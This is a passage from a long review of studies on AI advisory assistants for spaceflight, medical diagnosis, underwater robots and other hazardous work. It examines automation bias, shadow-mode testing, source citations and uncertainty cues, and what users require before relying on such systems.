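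A test of the design used a version of the 2015 ammonia alarm. A small robot drove to a mock equipment rack, took a picture and returned a simulated ammonia reading of zero. The system then ranked a faulty instrument as a more likely cause, and after a person approved the step, software reset the mock unit. The system still did not declare the cabin safe without a separate measurement of the air.

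The demonstration showed that the parts work together. It was an easy test of diagnosis, because a faulty instrument was one of the three listed causes from the start and the simulated readings pointed to it. Lopez-Francos and colleagues do not claim that the system improves diagnosis and leave measuring accuracy and workload to later studies.

### Shadow mode and the problem of quiet days

AstroForge, a Californian asteroid-mining company, plans to run its autonomy software, Solo, in shadow mode on an uncrewed spacecraft called DeepSpace-2 while controllers operate the spacecraft as usual. In *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*, Wall (2026) reports that Solo would then control a later mission, Autonomy-1, which is to receive no commands from the ground after it separates from its rocket.

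DeepSpace-2 had not flown as of 23 September 2026. Aerospace America reports that AstroForge finished assembling the 200-kilogram spacecraft by June and will launch it with a lunar lander. It will then swing around the Moon and travel for three to nine months to an asteroid that may be made of metal. AstroForge's *DeepSpace-2* page lists the launch for the fourth quarter of 2026. The company lost its first spacecraft in early 2025.

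Suppose the flight lasts 270 days and engineers compare Solo's decision with the controllers' once an hour, for a total of 6,480 comparisons. If a fault is present during only five of them, a program that always reports "no fault" would agree with the controllers 6,475 times, or 99.9% of the time, and miss every fault.

Quiet days are still useful for counting false alarms, which matter because people start to ignore a system that raises too many. But only the five faults test Solo's diagnoses. Even if Solo diagnosed all five correctly, and they were typical of the faults it would face later, its true error rate could be as high as 45%, by the same calculation as for Booz Allen's assistant on the ISS.

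Solo can also agree with the controllers when they are wrong. In 2013, controllers mistakenly attributed water in Luca Parmitano's helmet to his drink bag. If Solo had been shadowing them and made the same mistake, it would have scored well. Disagreements are more informative, but specialists have to work out afterwards whether Solo or the controllers were right, and sometimes they can't. For example, if Solo would have switched off a heater that the controllers left on, the telemetry does not show what would have happened to the spacecraft with the heater off.

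Engineers can learn more from shadow mode by scoring faults separately from routine operation and by including minor anomalies as well as emergencies. Selva estimates that something happens on the ISS every week that controllers cannot immediately explain. That would provide about 50 cases a year, compared with one or two urgent ones, although success with minor anomalies may not carry over to a failure that sets off 30 alarms at once.

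To test a system on the rarest faults, developers have to insert failures into recorded or simulated telemetry, as the Daphne-AT team did in HERA, but they can only insert failures that somebody has thought of. Real incidents such as the 2013 pump failure and the 2015 ammonia alarm avoid that limit, provided the developers have not already used them to write the system's rules or train its model.

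## Whether people notice wrong advice

Most of the assistants described so far rely on the operator to recognise and reject bad answers. Daphne-AT's laboratory trial could not test this because the assistant was nearly always right. In a simulated Mars habitat, a crew rated another assistant's answers, but nobody checked which answers were wrong. Better evidence comes from medicine, where experimenters have deliberately given doctors bad advice.

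### Seven people and a voice assistant

*Human-AI Interaction in Space* (Hilgers, Vanderdonckt and Vatavu, 2025) describes how seven "analog astronauts", people who live for a time as if on a space mission, used a voice assistant called Harmony. Their mission was at the Mars Desert Research Station in Utah, where another crew tried AI4U. A week before the mission, they used Harmony in one session, and they used it in three more during their two-week stay.

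A user clicked a mouse and asked a question aloud. Software turned the speech into text, an LLM answered, and another program read the answer out. The team first built a version with a local model, but during the mission they used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, because it gave faster and more relevant answers. The version the crew tested would therefore not have worked in a radio blackout.

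The researchers gave the crew 15 situations and let them word the questions themselves. In one, a technical fault had affected the water supply, and the user had to ask about other ways to purify water. Others involved a dislocated shoulder, hypothermia, and pancakes made from dehydrated ingredients. The researchers recorded how good each answer seemed, from 0 to 5, and how confident the user was in it, from 1 to 100%. After each session, the crew filled in a questionnaire on 13 aspects of using the system.

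All 13 average ratings stayed positive throughout, and the answers averaged 3.7 out of 5 for quality. Confidence was more moderate, at about 66%. Five of the questionnaire scores, including dependability and trustworthiness of content, fell over the sessions. Participants without relevant expertise repeatedly expressed doubts about answers on water purification and medicine.

The names of the scales are easy to misread. "Trust" measures whether users feel that their data are safe, and "dependability" measures whether they feel in control of the interaction. Only "trustworthiness of content" measures whether the information seems accurate and reliable. The crew's rating of Harmony's content fell while their "trust" score rose, so the rise does not show that they came to trust its advice more. Hilgers and colleagues add to the confusion by attributing the rise mainly to the quality of the answers.

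### Satisfaction without an answer key

The published study does not show whether participants recognised wrong advice, because it does not establish which of Harmony's answers were wrong and compare them with the ratings. Suppose Harmony advised boiling the water. A participant might rate this 5 out of 5 because it was clear and practical. Boiling kills germs, but the advice would be dangerous if the fault had let coolant into the water. Another participant might rate a correct answer 2 because it was too short.

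Doubting answers about an unfamiliar subject is also different from noticing a mistake. A biologist who distrusts everything Harmony tells her about plumbing will reject good and bad answers alike. The experts' lack of doubt could mean that they had checked the answers and found them correct, or that they had overlooked a mistake.

The water question received the lowest quality score, 1.9 out of 5, and only 29% of participants were satisfied at the first attempt, yet confidence in the answer was 69%, above the average. The confidence ratings may refer to later answers, after participants had reworded the question. The paper may also contain a labelling error. The language-learning question is reported as significantly different from two others, but the published confidence intervals fit the water question's scores.

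The decline over time is just as hard to interpret. The reported statistics imply that each person answered each of the 15 questions once during the mission, five per session, so the questions changed whenever the setting did. By the last session, the participants were tired and outdoors in heavy suits, and they had used Harmony several times. They may have rated its content lower because they had learned to see its mistakes, the questions were harder, or they were uncomfortable. With only seven participants and no comparison group, the study can't separate these explanations.

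People can be satisfied with bad answers in other settings too. Jonny Kim rated NealAI's help with the interface 4 out of 6, although NealAI had invented an answer. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), members of the public could not tell AI answers to medical questions from doctors' answers, and they rated even the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors'.

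Human-factors researchers therefore separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what a person does, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) explains. An astronaut may distrust an assistant and still follow it because she has no time to look for anything better. Two rates describe how well someone relies on advice:

adoption = wrong first answers that the person replaced with correct advice / all wrong first answers that met correct advice

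resistance = correct first answers that the person kept against wrong advice / all correct first answers that met wrong advice

A person who always follows the assistant has an adoption rate of 100% and a resistance rate of 0%, and a person who always ignores it has the reverse. Questionnaires do not measure either rate.

### Experiments with deliberate errors

Aviation researchers studied automation bias long before language models existed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms. In the first, users overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. In the second, they act on a wrong recommendation. Most of the recent medical experiments test the second form.

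In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs that covered how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors in three of the six cases.

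The physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Because only half the cases contained errors, the drop in scores on those cases was probably about twice as large. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

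This is good evidence that a course on AI does not fully protect doctors from bad advice. There was no untrained group, so the result doesn't show whether the course helped. There was also no group without AI, so the gap may include both doctors who followed a wrong suggestion and doctors who only missed the help a correct one would have given them.

The same problem affects an experiment on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 images with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

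| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

When people agree with wrong advice, they can be making a mistake they would have made without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but showed the doctors its possible diagnoses in only some of them. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion agreed with it 55.8% of the time. Those who hadn't seen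 it reached the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time, because the cases were hard and the mistakes tempting.

The assistant may therefore account for only the remaining 17 points, and chance could explain even that difference (p = 0.09). Without the second group, a reader would have attributed every shared mistake to the assistant. Overall, the assistant helped doctors include the correct diagnosis in their top three more often, in 74.6% of consultations rather than 62.3%. The doctors rated it highly. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes it.

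### When people ignore good advice

People can also do worse by trusting an assistant too little. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score among the 50 participants was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

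Many of the physicians with access to the model therefore did not benefit from answers better than their own. Some of the same researchers suspected that the physicians had not known how to question the model, and designed a more structured way of working. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested it with 70 clinicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. The clinician and a customised GPT-4 each analysed the case, then the software listed where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each diagnosis.

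Clinicians averaged 75% with conventional resources, 85% when the assistant gave its opinion first, and 82% when it gave its opinion second. The assistant alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from either assisted score. The paper's abstract gives 90% for the assistant, but that appears to be the median.

Everett and colleagues credit the improvement over the earlier trial to the new workflow. That is plausible, since the cases were the same and the unaided scores were nearly identical. But 32% of participants in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one, so greater familiarity may also have helped.

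The model's score when working alone does not show that it should decide without a clinician, because the written cases already contained the history, examination and test results. On a ship, somebody has to press on the patient's abdomen, and the model's diagnosis depends on how that person describes what happened.

Nearly all the clinicians enjoyed using the tool, and at least 96% said its recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses. Yet when the assistant gave its opinion second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases. In one conversation, the model wrongly classified a patient's temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C) as a fever. The clinician noticed and objected, and the model's next response accepted the correction. Designers hope for this kind of correction, but one example does not show how many similar errors clinicians missed.

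### Showing sources

Source links are the most common safeguard in spaceflight assistants. They work only if people can tell a passage that supports an answer from one that only covers the same subject. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians and CORA, an assistant for skin diseases. For each of 16 questions, the physician answered alone, saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and then kept or changed their own answer.

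Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones. Adoption and resistance were both about 64%, but they varied greatly with the physician's opinion of the sources:

| | No source seemed to support CORA's answer | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

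The physicians usually rejected wrong advice when its sources looked irrelevant. But when a source seemed to support the wrong answer, they accepted that answer in place of 15 of 23 correct first answers, even though the software had made them judge every source before they could continue.

The study included few cases of wrong advice, and the researchers did not assign good and bad sources at random. Cause and effect may run the other way, because a physician who already finds CORA's answer convincing may read a vague passage as support for it. The study also had no group that saw the answers without sources, so it cannot show whether the sources did more good than harm.

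*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large controlled experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources. Explanations without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Pictures meant to explain a model's reasoning do not reliably help either. In a trial described in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and such pictures did not eliminate the harm.

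These findings are compatible if sources help people mainly when the mismatch is obvious. The mismatch is harder to notice in the invented air-filter procedure for the wrong serial number, because the title and steps are right but the panel is wrong. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the software indicate whether a source proves an answer or only matches its subject.

### Showing uncertainty

A confidence score estimates how likely an answer is to be right. If a well-calibrated model gives ten answers a score of 80%, about two will be wrong, but the operator can't tell from the score which ones. This may be why, in an experiment described in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), confidence scores brought users' trust closer to the model's accuracy without improving their decisions.

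The level of detail at which uncertainty is marked also matters. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual pieces of text made people agree with the AI more often, and marking it on the relations stated in an answer made them click links or search the web less often. People apparently used the markings in place of their own checks. *PaperTrail* (2026), however, cites laboratory studies in which uncertainty cues reduced over-reliance and highlighting helped users catch errors.

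The most promising result comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial of the warnings. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious, deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

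The traffic light has an advantage over a model's confidence in itself because other models may not share its mistake, though they may have learned the same error from similar training data. Running them on board would also take a lot of memory. Three models the size of NealAI's would need 36 GB even at 4 bits per parameter. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show whether the benchmark figure, which needs less computing, would have been enough on its own.

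The advice was wrong in half of that trial's cases, which makes a warning more valuable than it would be where errors are rare. Suppose an assistant on a ship gives 100 answers and 5 are wrong. A warning light that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers would come on about 14 times. Only 4 of those answers would be wrong, so a crew might reasonably start to ignore the light.

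A warning can also do harm by making people reject good advice. An astronaut and her assistant might disagree in 100 cases, with the assistant right in 80 and the astronaut in 20. If a warning raises the share of wrong suggestions she rejects from 50% to 80%, she keeps six more correct answers. If it also lowers the share of correct suggestions she accepts from 70% to 55%, she rejects 12 more of them and makes six more errors overall. The warning could still be worthwhile if the six errors it prevented were deadly and the 12 it caused were minor.

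*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* reports a similar result from an experiment with 400 people. Researchers tried showing a permanent disclaimer, highlighting uncertain text, and giving advice that only implied the answer. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not make people better at choosing when to rely on the model. Some participants became more confident after relying on it badly.

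### Asking for the operator's judgement first

People who write down their own diagnosis before seeing the assistant's can compare the two. Everett and colleagues' trial is the most direct test of whether this order matters, and it found no significant difference in the overall score. On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

This result is weaker evidence against asking the person first than it seems. The assistant was usually right, so a sequence that encouraged people to follow it would tend to raise their scores. The researchers did not insert errors into its advice, so the trial can't show which sequence makes people better at catching a wrong answer.

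The model sometimes copied the clinician's diagnoses, even when instructed to disregard them. In a sample of cases where the clinician answered first, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. A safer program would withhold the person's answer until the model had finished its own.

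The same could happen on a spacewalk. If an astronaut tells her AI assistant that her drink bag is leaking and asks what to do about the water in her helmet, the assistant may treat the drink bag as the cause and help her with the wrong problem. The software could remove her guess and give the model only her observations of how much water there is, where it is collecting and whether it is increasing.

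Recording a judgement first also takes time and effort. A crew planning tomorrow's repair can easily spare both. During a rapid leak it may take too much of either, and a short procedure that the crew has practised would be safer than a discussion with an assistant.

### From clinics to crews

Trained crews have some advantages over the people in these experiments. They know their equipment and can often test a suggestion, as Chris Cassidy did when he told Luca Parmitano to drink his bag dry. A doctor working from a written case can't ask for another reading or watch what happens after the first treatment. Crew members can also challenge each other's conclusions, though two people who read the same screen may make the same mistake.

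No crew member is an expert in everything. When a familiar machine fails, Daphne-AT's experienced users in HERA may resemble the very experienced radiologists. A medical officer with 40 hours of training is closer to the inexperienced radiologists, and would probably be worse than the licensed physicians at noticing bad medical advice. The doctors' results are therefore more likely to understate the danger for the medical assistant than for a life-support assistant.

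In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an AI advised pathologists who were estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, with or without time pressure. The resulting errors seemed larger under time pressure, but the researchers had too little data to test this formally and relied on descriptive figures.

The 7% is also misleadingly low, because in most of the 560 assessments the pathologist had no chance to abandon a correct judgement for a wrong one. In the study of skin diseases, wrong advice overturned 17 correct answers, which is 2% of all 736 decisions but 35% of the 48 in which this could have happened. A developer who reports only the share of all decisions can make an assistant look safer than it is.

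Fatigue is a bigger uncertainty. The doctors' sessions lasted about 20 to 75 minutes, while a Mars crew might face an emergency after months of poor sleep. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a review of research from aviation, medicine and the military that attributes over-reliance to how people divide their attention. If that is right, an astronaut dealing with 30 alarms will check advice less carefully than a doctor with one case. Months of correct answers may make the astronaut even less careful, since the radiologists began trusting their fictitious product after only ten correct answers.

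Testing this in a practice habitat would require deliberately wrong advice. Members of a HERA crew working alone faced 12 faults with Daphne-AT's help in the first mission. If wrong advice coincided with a correct first judgement as rarely as it did with CORA, those 12 faults would produce less than one useful case. Researchers could insert wrong diagnoses among many correct ones over several weeks, including some late in a long shift, and give another crew the same faults without the assistant. The crews would have to consent beforehand to the possibility of wrong advice, without knowing when it might come.

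## Underwater, offshore and nuclear work

A remotely operated vehicle (ROV) is an unmanned underwater machine that a pilot steers through a cable. When an ROV behaves strangely, the pilot can usually stop it and take time to find out why, so trying an AI adviser is safer here than on a spacewalk. One of the best-documented advisers for this work is AURA, a fault-diagnosis prototype from Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh. Buchholz, Ellis and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *A Collaborative Reasoning Framework for Anomaly Diagnostics in Underwater Robotics* and report a test with a real vehicle in a water tank.

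### The work and the link

Offshore companies use ROVs to inspect, maintain and repair pipelines, valves and other equipment on the seabed. Nobody is on board, so the danger is that the vehicle will damage something or miss a fault. *Study of the Advantages and Disadvantages of Shore-Based ROV Inspections and Operations* (Thieme, Grøtli and colleagues, 2025), a report for Norway's offshore regulator, is concerned with leaks and equipment failures that could lead to a major accident. Mistakes are also expensive, because a single underwater campaign often costs more than £100,000, according to Marine Technology News' *SeaBot Maritime, GRi Simulations, Frontier Robotics Deliver Human-AI Autonomous Training Platform* (2026).

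The cable carries commands and pictures almost instantly, but many pilots now work from a control room on land, which adds a link between the shore and the ship. Thieme and colleagues found that this is already common for ROVs launched from ships, and list delay, limited bandwidth and lost data among its problems. James (2026), in *DeepOcean Completes First Remote Subsea Intervention & Onshore Leadership Milestone*, describes a job in the Norwegian Sea that DeepOcean led from land. Its staff also controlled one of the two ROVs from there, while a pilot on the ship controlled the other.

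Underwater vehicles without a cable usually communicate by sound, which travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second, so a message from a vehicle 3 km away takes two seconds to arrive. The link also carries very little data.

Drawing on experience at a NATO research centre, Celi, Zacchini and Ferri (2026) write in *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics* that the main delay in many sea trials is working out what state the vehicle is in. For example, a program may restart while the sound link gets worse and the instrument that measures speed over the seabed occasionally loses its signal. Each problem is manageable alone, but the operator has to find out which came first and whether it caused the others. The paper argues that LLMs should help with this kind of diagnosis but not control the vehicle directly.

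### How AURA reaches a diagnosis

JPL's engineers tried rover commands on a digital twin before sending them. AURA instead runs a twin alongside the real vehicle and gives both the same commands. If the vehicle turns left and the twin goes straight, the vehicle is probably either faulty or being pushed off course.

No simulation matches a real vehicle exactly, so the software first measures how much the two normally differ. It then calculates how unusual the current difference is:

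D² = (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

Here r lists the current differences in readings such as heading and depth, μ lists their normal averages, and Σ describes how much they normally vary, individually and together. The software raises an alarm when D² exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the differences in roll and depth vary independently around zero, usually by about 2° and 5 cm. If the vehicle rolls 4° further than the twin and sits 15 cm deeper, D² is (4/2)² + (15/5)² = 13. In normal operation, D² would exceed 9.2 only 1% of the time, so 13 is suspicious. But a threshold of 9.2 would be far too low in practice, because with one comparison a second it would produce about 36 false alarms an hour. Buchholz and colleagues leave the operator to deal with false alarms and do not report how often they occurred or how many faults the software missed.

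The software also adjusts its baseline for normal operation over time, so that a steady current does not keep setting off the alarm. This could hide a fault in a thruster that loses a little power every hour, because the change would look like a current. To reduce this risk, the software adjusts the baseline only while the operator has confirmed that the vehicle is working normally, but a slow fault is also hard for the operator to see.

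After an alarm, a small language model with 4 to 12 billion parameters describes the readings in words, for instance that the heading is 35° when it should be 2°. The model also receives similar cases from a database of earlier diagnoses. If an operator once traced such an error to magnetic interference, the description will include this and suggest that the vehicle may be near a large metal structure.

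A larger model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, then searches technical manuals and engineering forums, ranks the possible causes and presents the most likely one with its evidence. The operator can challenge this diagnosis or add information. The description of the fault comes from telemetry alone, without video or sonar, so a pilot who sees on camera that the cable has caught on a pipe has to tell the model.

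The larger model can search but cannot move the vehicle, so any repair or manoeuvre needs a person. Both models run on a computer at the surface. Buchholz and colleagues call independence from cloud services critical for remote work, but the larger model's only tool is called "Featured Cloud Search". A ship without an internet connection would presumably lose this source of evidence.

When the operator and the model agree on a cause, the software stores the case for next time. The operator's approval is therefore the check on both the current diagnosis and what AURA retrieves in future. If the operator accepts a wrong diagnosis, the software stores that too. The developers argue that one wrong case cannot dominate because the software ranks all stored cases by similarity. That may be true of a large database, but their test database held five cases, only one of which involved vertical movement.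 If that case had been wrong, AURA would probably have retrieved it every time the vehicle had trouble changing depth.

### The tank test

The researchers pushed or obstructed a BlueROV2, a small commercial ROV, while it tried to hold its position, change depth or turn. They worked through five such faults with AURA to fill the database, then tested new faults of the same three types, both with an empty database and with the five stored cases. They report five repetitions for each type.

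An expert with five years of ROV experience rated how specific the small model's description was, from 1 (wrong or useless) to 5 (identifies the exact cause). The researchers also counted how many conversation turns it took for the operator to be more than 90% confident of the diagnosis.

| Type of fault | Specificity, empty database | With five cases | Turns, empty database | With five cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
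| Disturbed while holding position | 2.6 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| Obstructed while changing depth | 2.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| Average of all three types | 2.7 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 1.8 |

The improvement is large, but the rating scale exaggerates it. To earn a 3, a description had to use stored cases to identify the most likely cause, which was impossible in the first condition because the database was empty. The model could still have earned a 4 or 5 by finding the cause without help, but an ordinary good answer was harder to score fairly.

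The shorter conversations are also hard to interpret. The researchers used the same faults in both conditions and do not say whether the same operator took part twice. An operator who had already diagnosed a fault, or had set it up, would need less convincing the second time. The reported average for turning faults with an empty database is 6.5 turns, which five conversations can't produce because the total would not be a whole number, so the researchers may have combined more runs than they describe.

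If AURA confidently suggests the wrong cause and the operator accepts it, the conversation is short, so it counts as an improvement. The experiments with doctors suggest that this is a real danger. Buchholz and colleagues don't report how many final diagnoses were correct, how long diagnosis took, or how a pilot would have done without AURA.

All the faults and stored cases were physical disturbances, so a system that diagnosed an obstruction every time would have done well. A harder test would include a failing thruster that makes the vehicle move as if its cable had caught. If the system misdiagnosed this as a snag, the pilot might waste time looking for one while the thruster got worse.

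The tank test is still good evidence that the whole chain can work on a real vehicle and that a few stored cases change what the model produces, but it doesn't do much to show that AURA makes diagnosis more accurate. The researchers plan sea trials with experienced engineers from outside their team and a comparison with conventional fault detection, which would answer much of the question about accuracy.

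### Restricting what the model can choose

The system described in *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (Ellis, Tran and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a vehicle can do a mission before it starts. It stores the vehicle's equipment in an ontology, a formal description of things and their relations, and uses fixed rules to work out what the vehicle can do. A language model compares this with the mission's requirements. Other models write the plan and call the software that carries it out, and the operator can approve or edit each call. In one test, the mission was to inspect a structure and test its anodes, metal blocks that corrode in place of the steel. When given the requirements, the best model, GPT-OSS, always correctly identified that a vehicle without a manipulator arm could do only the inspection. Without the requirements, it was right in two of five runs.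 It was less reliable at planning. All five of its plans for a plain inspection would have worked, but only two of five would have worked for the mission with anode testing. The researchers have run the system only in simulation, and tested execution only on a simple inspection in which nothing went wrong.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes Semantic Lookout, a system from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology for unmanned boats that people supervise from shore. When something unusual appears, such as a fire or a flag that warns of divers, conventional software finds the open water in the camera image and marks several short routes across it as safe options. A vision-language model picks one or has the boat hold its position. The model cannot invent a route of its own, but a marked route could still cross a pier if the software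 mistook the pier for water. The boat acts without waiting for approval, which goes beyond decision support, but the operator can take over with a joystick at any moment. In a test on 40 harbour scenes, the model's choices matched human judgements better than simple geometric rules did, and models that answered in under 10 seconds interpreted the scenes nearly as well as slower ones. The handover to a person worked in one run on the water.

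### Time to stop and a clear view

An ROV pilot watches the vehicle continuously and can let go of the joystick. The vehicle may remain caught on a pipe, but nobody's oxygen supply is at risk, so the pilot can discuss the problem with an adviser for several minutes. A person supervising a boat from shore may need longer to react, and an override button is of limited use while they are watching another boat. Christensen and colleagues cite research that found takeover times of more than 20 seconds likely on highly automated inland vessels, even in simplified tests. They also cite a study in which operators did worse when supervising three vessels than when supervising one.

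Stopping is not always safe. A boat near a burning ship has to move away, and a nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its operators still have to cool it.

Underwater, the operator may not be able to see whether the advice is right. *OceanGym* (2025) compared multimodal models with trained people who steered simulated vehicles by keyboard. The people completed 100% of the decision tasks in shallow water but 69.6% in dark, deep water. They did much better than all the models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but the fall in the human score is a problem for any system that relies on a person to catch the model's mistakes.

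Sonar can help underwater because it doesn't need light. *SonarLLM* (2026) presents a model that uses both sonar and camera images. In its paired examples, the camera view fades in cloudy water while the sonar image still shows the structure of the scene. But sonar can't show the printed number on a valve. If an assistant recommends closing valve 6 and mud hides the label, the pilot needs another way to identify the valve, such as its position on an approved drawing.

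### Oil wells, mines and reactors

There is less published testing on other hazardous sites. *PetroBench* (2026) reports that the petroleum industry mostly uses language models to explain and analyse, while engineers make the critical decisions. TADI, for example, answers questions about old drilling records from a North Sea oil field. *TADI* (Lu, 2026) reports that the software warns the user if an answer contains no measurements or no quotation from a daily report. This check catches an answer without evidence, but it would pass an answer whose quotation is real but doesn't support it. Suppliers also claim real use. Ocean News & Technology's *Generative Intelligence in Offshore Surveying* describes a language model for underwater surveys as "deployed in pilot scenarios", which doesn't show how often it was right.

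*From 3D Perception to Safety Reasoning* (2026) proposes a system for underground mines in which a language model points out complicated hazards while fixed rules handle immediate safety. The system still needs to be evaluated with mine staff.

The nuclear examples concern control rooms and test equipment. There appear to be no published test results for AI advisers for the robots that dismantle old nuclear sites. In *NuHF-Claw*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) tried a procedure assistant on a reactor simulator. The assistant estimates how likely the operator is to make a mistake and requires human approval when the risk exceeds a threshold. A language model helps produce that estimate, and if the estimate is too low, the system may not require approval when it should. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4o the temperature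 limits of a test rig and a digital twin's predictions. For one start-up of the rig, it recommended changing the controls in steps of 5% with 30-second pauses. The advice is sensible, but one start-up doesn't show that operators decide better with the model than without it.

The underwater, offshore and nuclear industries already have regulators and safety rules. Norway's offshore rules cover maintenance, risk management and the supervision of suppliers, and Thieme and colleagues report that early audits of work with remotely operated vehicles found shortcomings. They list the effect of AI on inspections as a subject for further study. The International Maritime Organization is drafting a code for autonomous ships. The draft that Christensen and colleagues used requires that a person can override the navigation system at all times and that the system cannot change the voyage plan without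 approval. An inspector can test the joystick override in an afternoon, but finding out whether the operator will recognise bad advice takes much longer.

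## What must be shown before operators rely on a system

No test can prove that a language model will work every time, which is what astronauts and their trainers want from an assistant. Developers can show that its errors are rare and that most would be caught before they did harm. How much evidence they need depends on what the assistant does.

### What users ask for

For *Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight*, Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson interviewed three astronauts and 12 other spaceflight specialists about voice assistants. The astronauts had spent about 900 days in space between them. The others were engineers, scientists and instructors, and several participants had used CIMON, the talking assistant on the ISS. The interviews lasted about half an hour each and covered what an assistant must do, where existing ones fall short, and whether the requirements differ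 between the ISS, the Moon and Mars. Two researchers independently sorted the transcripts into themes, then resolved their disagreements.

Four themes emerged: flexibility, reliability, working offline, and communicating through more than speech. One engineer said that things in space have to work "ten times out of ten". One instructor would keep AI assistants out of spacewalks and use them only in a support role until their responses are reliable. Another instructor said that spacewalkers on the ISS would always rather talk to the person on the ground they had trained with. They could not do that on Mars, and one astronaut wanted all the data and functions on hand so that he would not depend on a link to Mission Control.

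Some of these wishes conflict. Participants wanted an assistant that adapts to its user, for example by showing an astronaut a video of herself in training, doing a step she often gets wrong. Showing a video is harmless, but an assistant that shortened procedures for experienced users would behave differently with each astronaut, so a successful test with one would be weaker evidence that it works with another.

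Many of the complaints were about CIMON, Alexa and other older systems, so they are better evidence of what users expect than of what current models can do. Bensch and colleagues recommend retrieval, knowledge graphs and augmented reality, which Oliver Bensch had already proposed for the checklist assistant CORE. The interviews are stronger evidence for the requirements than for these solutions.

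Anderson (2026), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, studied more people, but in less depth. For her doctorate, she sent an anonymous online survey to 123 people in NASA's offices for astronauts and analog astronauts. Of the 27 who began it, 25 finished. About 63% were analog astronauts, and 30% had flown in space.

The survey described four situations, including routine checks, a faulty carbon dioxide scrubber and a hole in the hull. No one preferred an AI that decides entirely by itself, and nearly everyone wanted a human to be able to override it at all times. The most popular role was "Assistant", which the survey defined as executing commands under supervision. Executing commands goes beyond giving advice, so many respondents would apparently let software act if a person could stop it. In one situation, 92%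 wanted the AI to be at least 99% free of errors. As many as 84% wanted its decisions to be fully explainable.

An assistant that is 99% accurate falls far short of being right "ten times out of ten". A crew that asked it 20 questions a day would get a wrong answer about once every five days.

Anderson calculates a margin of error of 17.6 percentage points, but this covers only random sampling error. Her respondents chose to take part, and four-fifths of those she invited did not finish. Their unanimous wish to help develop and train any AI they would fly with, for example, may partly reflect who answers a survey about AI. Their rejection of full autonomy is more convincing because the interviews also support it.

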